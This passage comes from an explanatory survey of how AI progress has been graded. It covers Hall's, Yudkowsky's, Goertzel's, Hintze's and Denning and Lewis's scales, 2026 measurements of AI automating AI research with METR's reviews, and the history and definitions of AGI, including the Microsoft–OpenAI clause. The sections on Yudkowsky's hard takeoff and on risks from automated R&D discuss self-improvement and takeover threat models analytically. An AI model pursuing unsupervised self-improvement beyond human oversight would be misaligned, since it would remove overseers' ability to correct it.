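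#### The epihuman arithmetic

"Epi" means upon or after, and epihuman AI comes just after the diahuman phase, just above the range of individual people. Hall suggested two ways to imagine it. One is to take the ten smartest people you know, remove their egos and make a hundred copies of each, so that a thousand very bright people are willing to work on one project. The other is to give one very bright person a thousand times as long for any task.

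The factor of a thousand comes from the falling cost of computing. Hall reasoned that ten years after the first human-level AI that could learn, the same software would run about a thousand times as fast on a machine of the same price. This assumes that computers double in speed every year, which makes them 1,024 times as fast in ten years. Bostrom's 1998 paper gave the same thousandfold figure for that rate, but named eighteen months as the usual doubling time, at which the same increase would take fifteen years.

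Hall listed what such a machine could do. The last column below shows the time a person would need, which is a thousand times Hall's figure.

| Task | Hall's time | A thousand times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Read an average book with full understanding | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| Take a college course, with homework and research | 10 minutes | 167 hours |
| Research and write a book | 2–3 hours | 2,000–3,000 hours |
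| Produce a lifetime's intellectual work | About 2 weeks | About 38 years |

Most of these examples fit the claim of a speed a thousand times human. A college course takes around 167 hours, and 2,000 hours is about a year of full-time work. The book example is too generous. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs more than five hours for a book of 80,000 words, so a machine a thousand times faster would take about 19 seconds. Reading the book in one second would require nearly 20,000 times human speed.

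His two descriptions of epihuman AI are also less alike than they seem. A thousand people can't read one book a thousand times faster than one person can if someone has to understand all of it. The table therefore describes the single fast thinker, which Bostrom would later call a speed superintelligence. The thousand copied friends are a collective superintelligence. They would do better than the fast thinker at work that needs many people at once, and they could disagree with one another, although there would be only ten different minds among them.

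Hall estimated that an epihuman AI could earn at least $100 million a year in the 2007 economy by consulting and starting businesses. In effect, he valued the machine as a thousand good American professionals, each earning $100,000, an ordinary salary at the time. The estimate is reasonable for the first such machine, but those earnings would probably not last, because anyone could buy the same software and hardware, and competition between the machines would drive down the price of their work.

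He didn't think a machine of this kind could take over the world, or even an established industry, though it might come to lead a new one, as Google had. A thousand good people would make up the research department of one large company, and the world has many such departments.

An epihuman AI would roughly meet Good's definition, since it could far outdo any one person at most intellectual work, and Good would have expected it to set off an intelligence explosion. Hall expected something much slower. He estimated that about a thousand top people were then working on the basic questions of AI research, so an epihuman AI that worked on nothing else could improve itself about as fast as the field was already improving. It would then have no time to earn its hundred million. Hall compared the machine with the group that does the research, which Good's definition does not do.

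#### The hyperhuman step

"Hyper" means over or above, like the Latin "super", but English usually uses it for the greater excess. Hall gave the example of supersonic aircraft, which fly faster than sound, and hypersonic aircraft, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. A hyperhuman AI is equivalent to a thousand epihuman ones, or a million very bright people. At the same yearly doubling, faster computers alone would produce it ten years after the epihuman level.

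The scale above the human range is therefore a headcount, multiplied by a thousand at each step. Unlike "far", "much" or the comparison with a mouse, a headcount sets a threshold that one could at least try to check, by comparing a machine's output with that of a large organization. But it has no obvious place for Vinge's strong superhumanity, which more or faster minds of a lesser kind could not match, just as a million fast dogs would not add up to one person. Hall could accept this because he thought human intelligence was already universal, meaning that people can learn to do any kind of thinking, given enough time. If he was wrong, a machine could rank below the epihuman level by headcount and still have ideas that no number of people would ever reach.

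A million people is not many by the standards of modern science, since UNESCO put the number of researchers in the world at more than six million in 2007. Bostrom had said that the scientific community was not a superintelligence. A hyperhuman AI would differ from that community mainly in being a single system that could apply everything it knew to one problem and answer questions immediately.

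## Stages by what a system can learn and how it changes itself

Hall expected machines that learn for themselves to be the core of his diahuman phase, and Moravec gave each generation of robots its own kind of learning. Both treated learning as one criterion among several, but other writers made it the main one and sorted machines by how they form concepts, what they remember or whether they can redesign themselves. The interest in redesign goes back to Good's argument that a machine better than people at designing machines would design its own successor.

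### Yudkowsky's milestones for a seed AI

In *Milestones for GISAI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the steps by which he thought programmers could build his self-improving seed AI. GISAI stands for "General Intelligence and Seed AI", the title of a longer document he had written on the subject.

At the first of Yudkowsky's milestones, the system's parts work separately. At the second, they work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought. The programmers choose the thought and its symbols in advance, then debug the system until it produces that thought. The machinery they debug is general, and they write no special code for that thought.

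The work then splits into three tracks. A symbol is roughly a concept, a thought is a structure of symbols, and deliberation is a sequence of thoughts in which each triggers the next.

| Track | Early milestone | Middle milestone | Last milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Programmers write the symbol "three billiard balls" by hand | They delete it, and the system forms it again | The system forms "number" by itself |
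| Thoughts | A few fixed patterns with gaps to fill | Enough patterns for simple plans, at the level of "See Spot run" | Symbols combine as freely as words in a sentence |
| Deliberation | One planned image sets off one planned thought | A planned sequence of thoughts | Thoughts follow one another without a plan |

He used billiard balls to illustrate how a system might acquire a concept. Programmers could give it the concept of "three billiard balls" by storing an example and a procedure that pairs each ball in the example with one in view. If no ball is left unpaired, there are three in view. They would then extend this to three sets of four balls and to counting, and write a symbol for "number" in general.

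Next they would delete the "three" they had built and try to get the system to form it again, first with every step scripted and then without help, in a simulated world where three is obvious and useful to notice. Yudkowsky expected the last step, in which the system forms "number" for itself, to be extremely difficult.

A system has a separate position on each of the scale's three tracks. Yudkowsky guessed that programmers could teach a system noughts and crosses once it had real sequences of thoughts, even if those thoughts were simple patterns and people had written all its symbols. He expected unplanned deliberation to come first, then free combination of symbols, then independent concepts.

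Language models learned about numbers from text, without anyone programming "three" into them by hand. They could use number words and combine words freely for years before developers trained them to work through problems in long chains of steps. His order was therefore wrong for the systems that have come furthest. However, the people who wrote the text already had the concept, and his test was whether a system would form it from dealing with objects.

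He also grouped the whole project into three stages:

- In stage I, the system reaches for general intelligence and modifies itself without understanding what it is doing. Yudkowsky's model was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat whose rules of thumb could improve other rules of thumb.
- In stage II, it uses its general intelligence to understand and change its own design. It eventually rewrites itself in machine code, the instructions that a processor runs directly.
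- In stage III, its skills rise to human level, above all its skill at design, or it gets more computing power. People now teach it more than they program it.

Yudkowsky expected stage III to be the quickest, even if it took more human effort in total, because people could give their help in general terms. Stages I and II differ in how the system changes itself, but stage III ends at a level of skill that we can only define by comparison with people.

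He defined a "hard takeoff" as a climb in self-improvement that "does not require significant additional human input" and does not stop until the system is well above human intelligence. He warned that the term does not refer to the moment when a system first changes its own code, or to the end of stage II. His definition does not specify a speed, although people now often use the phrase for a rise that takes hours or days. Because the definition includes the end point, an observer could be sure of a hard takeoff only after it had happened.

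Yudkowsky gave three answers to when a takeoff might begin, depending on why one asks. A cautious forecaster should assume that humanlike intelligence will take a great deal of work in stage III. Someone responsible for safety should assume that a takeoff could conceivably begin in stage I or II, and finish the safety work before then. His own guess was that it would begin after the system thought in a humanlike way but well before it was equal to a human. He knew how to build several things that he thought would be sufficient for a takeoff, but he did not know which of them were necessary, so he couldn't assume that a system was safe because it lacked one of them.

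### Five levels inside one mind

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) used "levels" to mean layers within a single mind rather than stages. The five layers are code, sensory modalities (such as vision), concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A working mind needs all of them at once, just as a body needs its cells, tissues and organs.

Suppose a machine notices that a billiard ball is missing. Its visual modality represents the table, its concept of "three" specifies how many balls there should be, and a thought combines these into the judgement that one is gone. Deliberation is the series of thoughts in which it works out where to look, and code underlies all of these processes.

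Ranking a machine at level three of this list would make no sense, because Yudkowsky compared the parts of a mind with organs. Removing the heart stops the whole body rather than making it less efficient. A robot at the lizard stage of Moravec's scale, by contrast, works well without anything from the monkey stage. The 2001 milestones can be applied to the layers, since their three tracks measure how far a system's concepts, thoughts and deliberation have developed.

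The layers also led Yudkowsky to expect a different path from Moravec's. Evolution produced very complex animals without general intelligence long before it produced people, and Moravec's robots were to follow roughly that route. Yudkowsky thought designers could plan ahead, first building a crude version of every part to make a "complete but imbecilic mind" and then improving it, so the mind would be general before it was very skilled.

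The 2002 paper sets out four graded tests of how well a mind's internal model fits the world. At the lowest grade, the model only matches what is there, such as where a ball lies on the table. At the second, it predicts what will happen, such as where the ball will roll. At the third, the mind uses predictions to choose between actions. At the fourth, it reasons backwards from the result it wants, such as a ball in the pocket, to the stroke that would produce it. These tests go further than the 1943 tree, which stopped at prediction, because they can separate a program that only forecasts from one that plans.

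### Goertzel and Bugaj's stages of childhood

The psychologist Jean Piaget held that children's thinking develops through a fixed series of stages. In 2006 Goertzel and Bugaj adapted his stages for programs that reason with uncertain information. Their example was Novamente, an AI system Goertzel was developing that learned in a simulated world. Goertzel (2007) thought the project was unusual in its focus on how things like a self and reflective awareness emerge from lower-level learning, which may be why Piaget's theory appealed to him.

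They defined each stage by what the system can do, as in Piaget, and by how it controls its own reasoning. A program that knows a thousand facts can draw an enormous number of conclusions from them, most of them useless, so it needs a way to decide which to pursue.

| Stage | What it can do, with Piaget's examples | How it controls its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Infantile | Explores, and learns that a toy under a cloth still exists | By built-in rules |
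| Concrete | Knows that water poured into a taller glass is still the same amount | By what has worked in similar cases |
| Formal | Finds out what makes a pendulum swing faster by changing one thing at a time | By reasoning about reasoning itself |
| Reflexive | Changes the internal structure of its own mind | By rewriting the methods it reasons with |

The reflexive stage resembles Yudkowsky's stage II. Piaget had no such stage because people can't rewire their brains at will.

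Using two criteria, what a system can learn and how it changes itself, helps as long as they agree. In a child they more or less have to agree, because each stage grows out of the one before, but a machine need not develop in that order. A language model can explain the pendulum experiment, which belongs to the formal stage, without ever having looked for a toy under a cloth, as infants do at an earlier stage. A short program can edit its own code without being able to reason, so self-modification is a poor sign of a high stage unless the system has already passed through the earlier ones.

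### Hintze's four types

Hintze published a simpler scale in 2016 in *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the general public. It distinguishes the early stages by memory and the later ones by what a machine can model.

"Reactive" machines respond only to the present. Hintze's main example was Deep Blue, which could look ahead at possible moves but, apart from a rule about repeated moves, ignored everything that had happened before the current position. Machines with "limited memory" include self-driving cars, which watch other vehicles over time to judge their speed and direction but don't build up these observations into experience as a human driver does. Hintze said machines of these two types already existed, and he placed two future types above them. Machines with a "theory of mind" would understand that others have thoughts and feelings that affect what they do, and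 the highest type would be aware of themselves.

Deep Blue's low rank is due more to the nature of chess than to the machine's ability. The board shows nearly everything a player needs to know, so remembering earlier moves would hardly have helped, whereas a driver needs memory. Any machine given a task like chess will look reactive, however well it performs.

Language models are hard to place. A chatbot uses the earlier part of a conversation, which gives it limited memory, but its parameters don't normally change between conversations, so, like the car, it lacks lasting experience. It can also tell you what a character in a story wrongly believes, but Hintze offered no test of whether it understands that belief, which is a version of the question that Searle and his critics argued over. It is difficult to see what an outward test for self-awareness would be.

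### Denning and Lewis's ranking by learning power

The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis wanted to help people judge when to trust AI systems, and thought talk of intelligence made this harder. In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019), they ranked machines so that those at each level can learn things that those at lower levels cannot. They later revised the ranking in *An AI Learning Hierarchy* (Communications of the ACM).

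| Level | 2019 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automation, such as a thermostat | Basic automation |
| 1 | Rule-based systems, such as Deep Blue | Rule-based systems |
| 2 | Supervised learning | Supervised learning |
| 3 | Unsupervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
| 4 | Interaction among many agents | Generative AI, such as ChatGPT |
| 5 | Creative AI | Reinforcement learning |
| 6 | Aspirational AI | Human–machine interaction |
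| 7 | | Aspirational AI |

In supervised learning, a trainer shows the machine examples with the right answers, such as photographs of faces with names. Denning and Lewis pointed out that the result can be fragile, since a few spots of masking tape on a stop sign can make a network read it as a speed limit. In unsupervised learning, nobody supplies the answers. Their example was AutoClass, a NASA program of 1988 that sorted 5,425 observations from an infrared telescope into classes it found itself. It agreed with the astronomers' classification in every case but one, which the astronomers came to regard as a discovery. In reinforcement learning, the machine learns from rewards. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned this way by playing against itself, and reached grandmaster level at Go in 13 days.

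The revision defines learning power more exactly. One machine has more of it than another if, in a reasonable time, it can learn some tasks that the other cannot. This definition does not put machines in order. AlphaZero can learn Go from the rules alone, to a level that language models have not reached through training on text, but it cannot learn to translate a letter. By the definition, each has more learning power than the other. This may be why reinforcement learning moved. Denning and Lewis put AlphaZero at level 3 in 2019, and the revision puts it above generative AI.

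Some of their placements do not fit the criterion either. They kept Samuel's draughts program at level 1 with the rule-based systems, although they describe it as self-improving. The level for human–machine interaction covers teams, such as the pairs of people and computers that once beat the best chess programs, and a team is not a machine with a new way of learning. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

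Denning and Lewis concluded that no machine yet built has any intelligence. In 2019 they also concluded that human intelligence is not computable, which they softened in the revision to an "intriguing possibility". But they had designed their hierarchy not to depend on any definition of intelligence, so a machine's place in it can't show that the machine lacks intelligence. Their verdict on machines comes from the top level, which they reserved for machines that understand, are conscious and feel compassion, none of which measures what a machine can learn.

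They also had reasons that do not depend on the hierarchy. Experts often can't state what they know as rules, and much human knowledge exists only in communities of people who talk to one another. The first is a strong objection to rule-based systems but a much weaker one to networks, which learn from examples. The second is harder to assess now that language models learn from what those communities have written.

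### How much of AI research does AI do?

AI companies now use a criterion close to Yudkowsky's, the share of the work of building better AI that current systems do. One important difference is that a seed AI rewrites itself, while today's systems help people build and train a successor without changing themselves.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an "R&D Automation Index" in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale of six automation levels by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. At AL0, AI takes no part, and AL1 and AL2 cover lesser degrees of help. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.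 At AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, a system finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use with no human involvement.

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5. The index is therefore a scale of autonomy for one kind of work.

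According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages of July 2026. It sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 groups, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the automation level.

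Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic itself pointed to the weaknesses of having AI judge AI's work and of having no standard method. The threshold is also a problem, because there is no sharp boundary between "large parts under close direction" and "most of the task under supervision". If many kinds of work were just below AL4 in the spring, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of them into it by August. The rise is probably real, but its steepness depends on where the threshold is.

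OpenAI set milestones instead of using an index. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought an "intern-level" research assistant was plausible by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). In September 2026 the company said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

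The definition leaves out how often the system must succeed. In an update with figures up to October, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. The two claims are compatible, because agents that fail at most one-day tasks when working alone may still do some tasks of several days with a person's help, but an employer would expect more of an intern. The results also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

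The intern was also much better at carrying out research than at directing it. OpenAI used another Epoch AI framework to sort its agents' work into six phases of research, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that high-level planning remained rare.

### Whether research is actually faster

AI can do a large share of research work without speeding up research in proportion. If it did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also speeds up work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because its work still takes supervision and computing time. OpenAI similarly expected overall progress to lag behind its figures on agent use, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

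In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Later evidence from outside the company points to a larger effect. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

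The two assessments are closer than they look. If the rate did double and AI caused at least half of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1 to 1.5 times the old rate, so AI made progress about 1.3 to 2 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Anthropic's "significantly faster but not yet twice as fast" falls within that range, and METR's assessment came two months later.

Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models can argue that progress has not sped up, apart from one jump. The case for a doubling depends on including models that Anthropic had not released, which few outsiders can examine. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

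METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered the February edition of Anthropic's Risk Report, objected that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it. If so, waiting for AL5 to raise the alarm would be too late. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

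Yudkowsky's definition of a hard takeoff requires improvement to be fast and to continue without much human help. That depends on whether improvements become harder to find as a system gets better, a question Hanson raised in 1998. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

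## The term AGI and its definitions as a single threshold

The older scales sort machines into several levels, while most definitions of AGI written between 1997 and 2018 have a single threshold. That threshold differs between definitions, partly because the term was needed for different purposes, including a warning about war, a book title and a survey question.

### Gubrud's replacement for human brains

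The first recorded use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about a future arms race. Gubrud warned of two technologies that might arrive in the first few decades of the twenty-first century. One was molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble weapons and copies of themselves from molecules. The other was AI that could run factories and armies without people.

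Gubrud thought that people, rather than materials or technology, limited how much a country could produce and how hard it could fight. Even highly motivated weapons workers in the Cold War got tired, made mistakes and went home to rest, and people resist being sent into senseless wars. Computers had helped people work faster, but nobody had a general replacement for the human brain. Gubrud called such a replacement "advanced artificial general intelligence."

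By his definition, such a system must rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, be able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The system does not have to copy the brain, be conscious or have any ability that its work does not require.

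The requirement of complexity and speed resembles Moravec's criterion, and Gubrud cited Moravec when he predicted that computers would overtake brains, for the same cost, within a few decades. A machine could be able to take a person's place at work, as the definition also requires, without matching the brain's complexity and speed. A system that ran mines and planned battles on a tenth of a brain's computing power would not be an AGI by Gubrud's definition, though it would be just as dangerous. He probably would not have insisted on the complexity and speed requirement, since he wrote that what mattered was whether such systems could replace human brains.

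Gubrud expected AI to be only roughly humanlike and to bypass human equivalence, much as Hall argued ten years later. Like Yudkowsky a year after him, he thought that even a machine that only reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass people, because it would not tire and a factory could make copies that did not need twenty years of education. Gubrud's definition therefore sets a minimum that he did not expect any real system to match exactly.

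### How Legg, Goertzel and Pennachin chose the name

AI researchers took little notice of Gubrud's phrase, and the name came into general use in another way. In about 2002, Goertzel and Pennachin were editing a book on ways to build AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that they had provisionally called it "Real AI" but expected the title to cause arguments. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview by the research institute MIRI, he explained that narrow AI is real AI too.

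Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but liked it better than the alternatives. The name also recalled the "g factor" of psychology, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. A few years later, somebody told him about Gubrud's paper.

Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, used the term for a kind of research. They wrote that AGI work differed from ordinary AI research in its explicit focus on engineering general intelligence in the short term. They contrasted it with narrow AI, such as programs for playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars, which accounted for most AI work at the time. They also distinguished it from purely theoretical work on the nature of intelligence.

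They described AGI systems, "loosely speaking", as having a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control. Such systems can also solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. The description does not compare the systems with humans, so it sets no level of performance they must reach. Read literally, it might include a machine with the abilities of a clever ape. Such a machine would have been an enormous achievement in 2007, but it could not run Gubrud's factory. The lack of a required level matters less in a label for a research field than in a test of whether the field has succeeded.

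The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil was then using "strong AI" to mean nearly the same thing, defining it in 2005 as machine intelligence "with the full range of human intelligence". Searle had used the term for a claim about whether computers can have minds, not what they can do.

This ambiguity was one of Goertzel's reasons for avoiding the phrase. The other was that calling existing systems "weak", the opposite of "strong", seemed needlessly insulting to their builders, since Deep Blue was a rather strong chess player. Kurzweil instead used "narrow" as the opposite of "strong". Goertzel found this pairing awkward, but AI researchers now commonly contrast "narrow" AI with AGI.

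The word "general" is also a problem if taken literally. Goertzel conceded that no real system will ever be totally general, because each will be better at some kinds of problems than others. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, went further in 2022 and proposed replacing "AGI" with "human-level AI". He argued that human intelligence is itself very specialized, and that we don't notice because we can only think of tasks we can understand. If so, a machine could match people at everything they do and still be competent at only a tiny fraction of possible tasks. Most definitions avoid this problem by counting only tasks that people do, and often only those they are paid to do.

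### Definitions by the work a machine can do

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on the robot Shakey, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Unlike the Turing test, the employment test also lets researchers measure progress toward its threshold, by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

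The percentage depends on the list of jobs. In a 1947 lecture, Turing said that the machine he was designing could do any job of a "human computer", a person whose work was calculation, in one ten-thousandth of the time. Electronic computers later took over that occupation completely. If Nilsson's examiners drew up a new list every ten years, each job that machines had taken over would drop off, and the score could stay low while machines did more of the work. To avoid this, the examiners would need to keep the old list or at least count the jobs that had disappeared.

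The test also does not distinguish one general system from thousands of narrow ones. Separate machines for each occupation would together score 100%. Nilsson knew that people could try to pass this way, and argued for building general-purpose systems that could learn any of the jobs, as people do. But this was advice about how to pass the test, and following it does not affect the score.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for their survey of AI researchers, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They avoided the term AGI because it might associate the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. They defined an HLMI as a system that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Survey respondents need to read a definition the same way, but this one doesn't settle whether a machine that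 performs surgery has to match a typical surgeon or a typical person, who can't operate.

Katja Grace and her colleagues kept the name HLMI in their surveys, which began in 2016, but redefined it as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2014 definition covered only "most professions" and had no cost criterion. A robot that folded a hotel's laundry as well as its staff, but at ten times the cost, would count towards the 2014 definition but not the later one.

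The wording has a large effect on forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by people, compares two answers from the survey that Grace and her colleagues ran in 2023. The median date for HLMI was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median date for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later than the date for HLMI.

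Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as ability, which would explain some delay, but the questionnaire told people to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. Since a job consists of tasks, machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close. Many respondents probably reacted to the picture each phrase brought to mind. Sarma and colleagues also report that a change of framing can move the date for a single definition by ten to fifteen years. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement, since people who share a definition and look at the same data still give very different dates.

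OpenAI's 2018 Charter gives the most influential of these definitions, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "outperform" sets a higher standard than Nilsson's "acceptably", and requiring autonomy excludes a system that does excellent work only under constant supervision.

"Most" is harder to interpret. Imagine an economy of 100 workers, in which 40 have office jobs at $90,000 a year and 60 work in kitchens, hospitals and building sites at $40,000. A system that outperforms all the office workers and none of the others covers 60% of the wages but only 40% of the workers. It is an AGI if we measure economically valuable work by pay, but not if we count jobs. Most of today's systems work on a screen, so whether they qualify could easily depend on this choice.

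| Definition | What the machine must do | Compared with | How much | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Take the place of human intelligence in industry and war | Whoever would otherwise do the work | "Essentially any phase" | Work outside industry and war |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Show human intelligence | Humans in general | The full range | Any test |
| Nilsson, 2005 | Do jobs acceptably | People in those jobs | All jobs, with a score for part of them | Unpaid work, and generality |
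| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | Understand and control itself, and learn to solve new problems | Nobody | A "reasonable degree" | Any human standard |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2014 | Carry out professions at least as well | A typical human | Most | Cost |
| Grace and colleagues, from 2016 | Do tasks better and more cheaply | Human workers | Every task | Whether one system must do them all |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Outperform people with high autonomy | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | Unpaid work, and learning |

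OpenAI has used more than one definition of AGI. An older version of its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. In a 2025 blog post, Altman called AGI a weakly defined term and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". A system could meet this description but not the Charter's, because "at human level" is less than "outperform" and "many" can be far less than "most".

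Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to making economic value the goal of research at all. They argue that it reduces scientific, engineering and social questions to money, and that companies have incentives to adopt this goal regardless of its merit. Under the Charter's definition, a machine that cared for elderly parents very well would count only to the extent that someone pays for that work, and families do much of it unpaid. Someone who only wants to forecast AI's effect on wages may reasonably accept this limitation, but that use is a poor reason to call what the definition measures general intelligence.

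### The $100 billion clause

For several years a definition of AGI also had legal consequences. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Willison (2026), follows what happened to this condition. Because OpenAI could benefit at Microsoft's expense by declaring AGI early, the two companies needed a more precise definition than the Charter's.

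In December 2024 The Information reported on the 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this sum as an addition to a test much like the Charter's. In both accounts the profit is a necessary condition, although people often repeat the story as if profit were the whole definition.

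Profit is a flawed measure of a machine's capability. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. A very capable system might earn its owner little if several competitors sold equally good ones. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so a system that passed the Charter's test by outperforming people at most paid work could presumably earn the required $100 billion quickly unless competition was fierce.

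The condition makes more sense as a way to protect investors, since it prevented OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights before its systems could earn enough to pay the early investors in full. That could have taken a long time, as OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a different safeguard, an independent expert panel that would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Less now depended on the panel's decision, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner. But once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever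 came first. The announcement did not include the definition of AGI that the panel would apply.

According to Willison, the companies stated in February 2026 that the contract's definition of AGI and the process had not changed. Two months later they dropped the link between payments and AGI. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

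The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both inferred that the clause had ended. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later confirmed it. The newsletter Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), citing the news site Axios, reports that on 3 September he said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said he personally thought OpenAI had reached it.

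OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter's definition, but now emphasizes it less. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compares the Charter with the principles Altman published in April 2026 and finds the principles more concerned with the present and with politics. Payments under the two companies' contract no longer appear to depend on whether OpenAI has built an AGI.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

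Legg, who had proposed the name AGI, also tried to define intelligence without comparing machines with people. He and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence from different fields. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed the common ideas into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

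An agent here is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent does something, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. A game of noughts and crosses is a simple environment, with a reward for winning. The agent's score in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Legg and Hutter then added up the scores over all environments that a computer program could simulate:

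$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

In this formula, $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the intelligence of the agent $\pi$, $E$ is the set of computable environments, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's score in the environment $\mu$. The complexity $K(\mu)$ is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra digit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. The weights add up to no more than 1, so an agent's intelligence can't exceed 1 even though there are infinitely many environments.

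Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 and weights of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.03125. A specialist with a perfect score in the most complex environment and zero in the other two has an intelligence of 0.031. A generalist that gets half marks in all three has an intelligence of half the sum of the weights, or 0.203, which is about six and a half times as much.

This result depends on which environment the specialist masters. A specialist with a perfect score only in the simplest environment gets 0.25 and beats the generalist. The formula rewards breadth only if no single environment has too much weight. With infinitely many environments, an agent needs breadth to get close to the maximum score, but the broader of two agents may still score lower.

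The formula also has no threshold. Someone using it to define AGI would have to choose one, such as the average person's score, which nobody can calculate.

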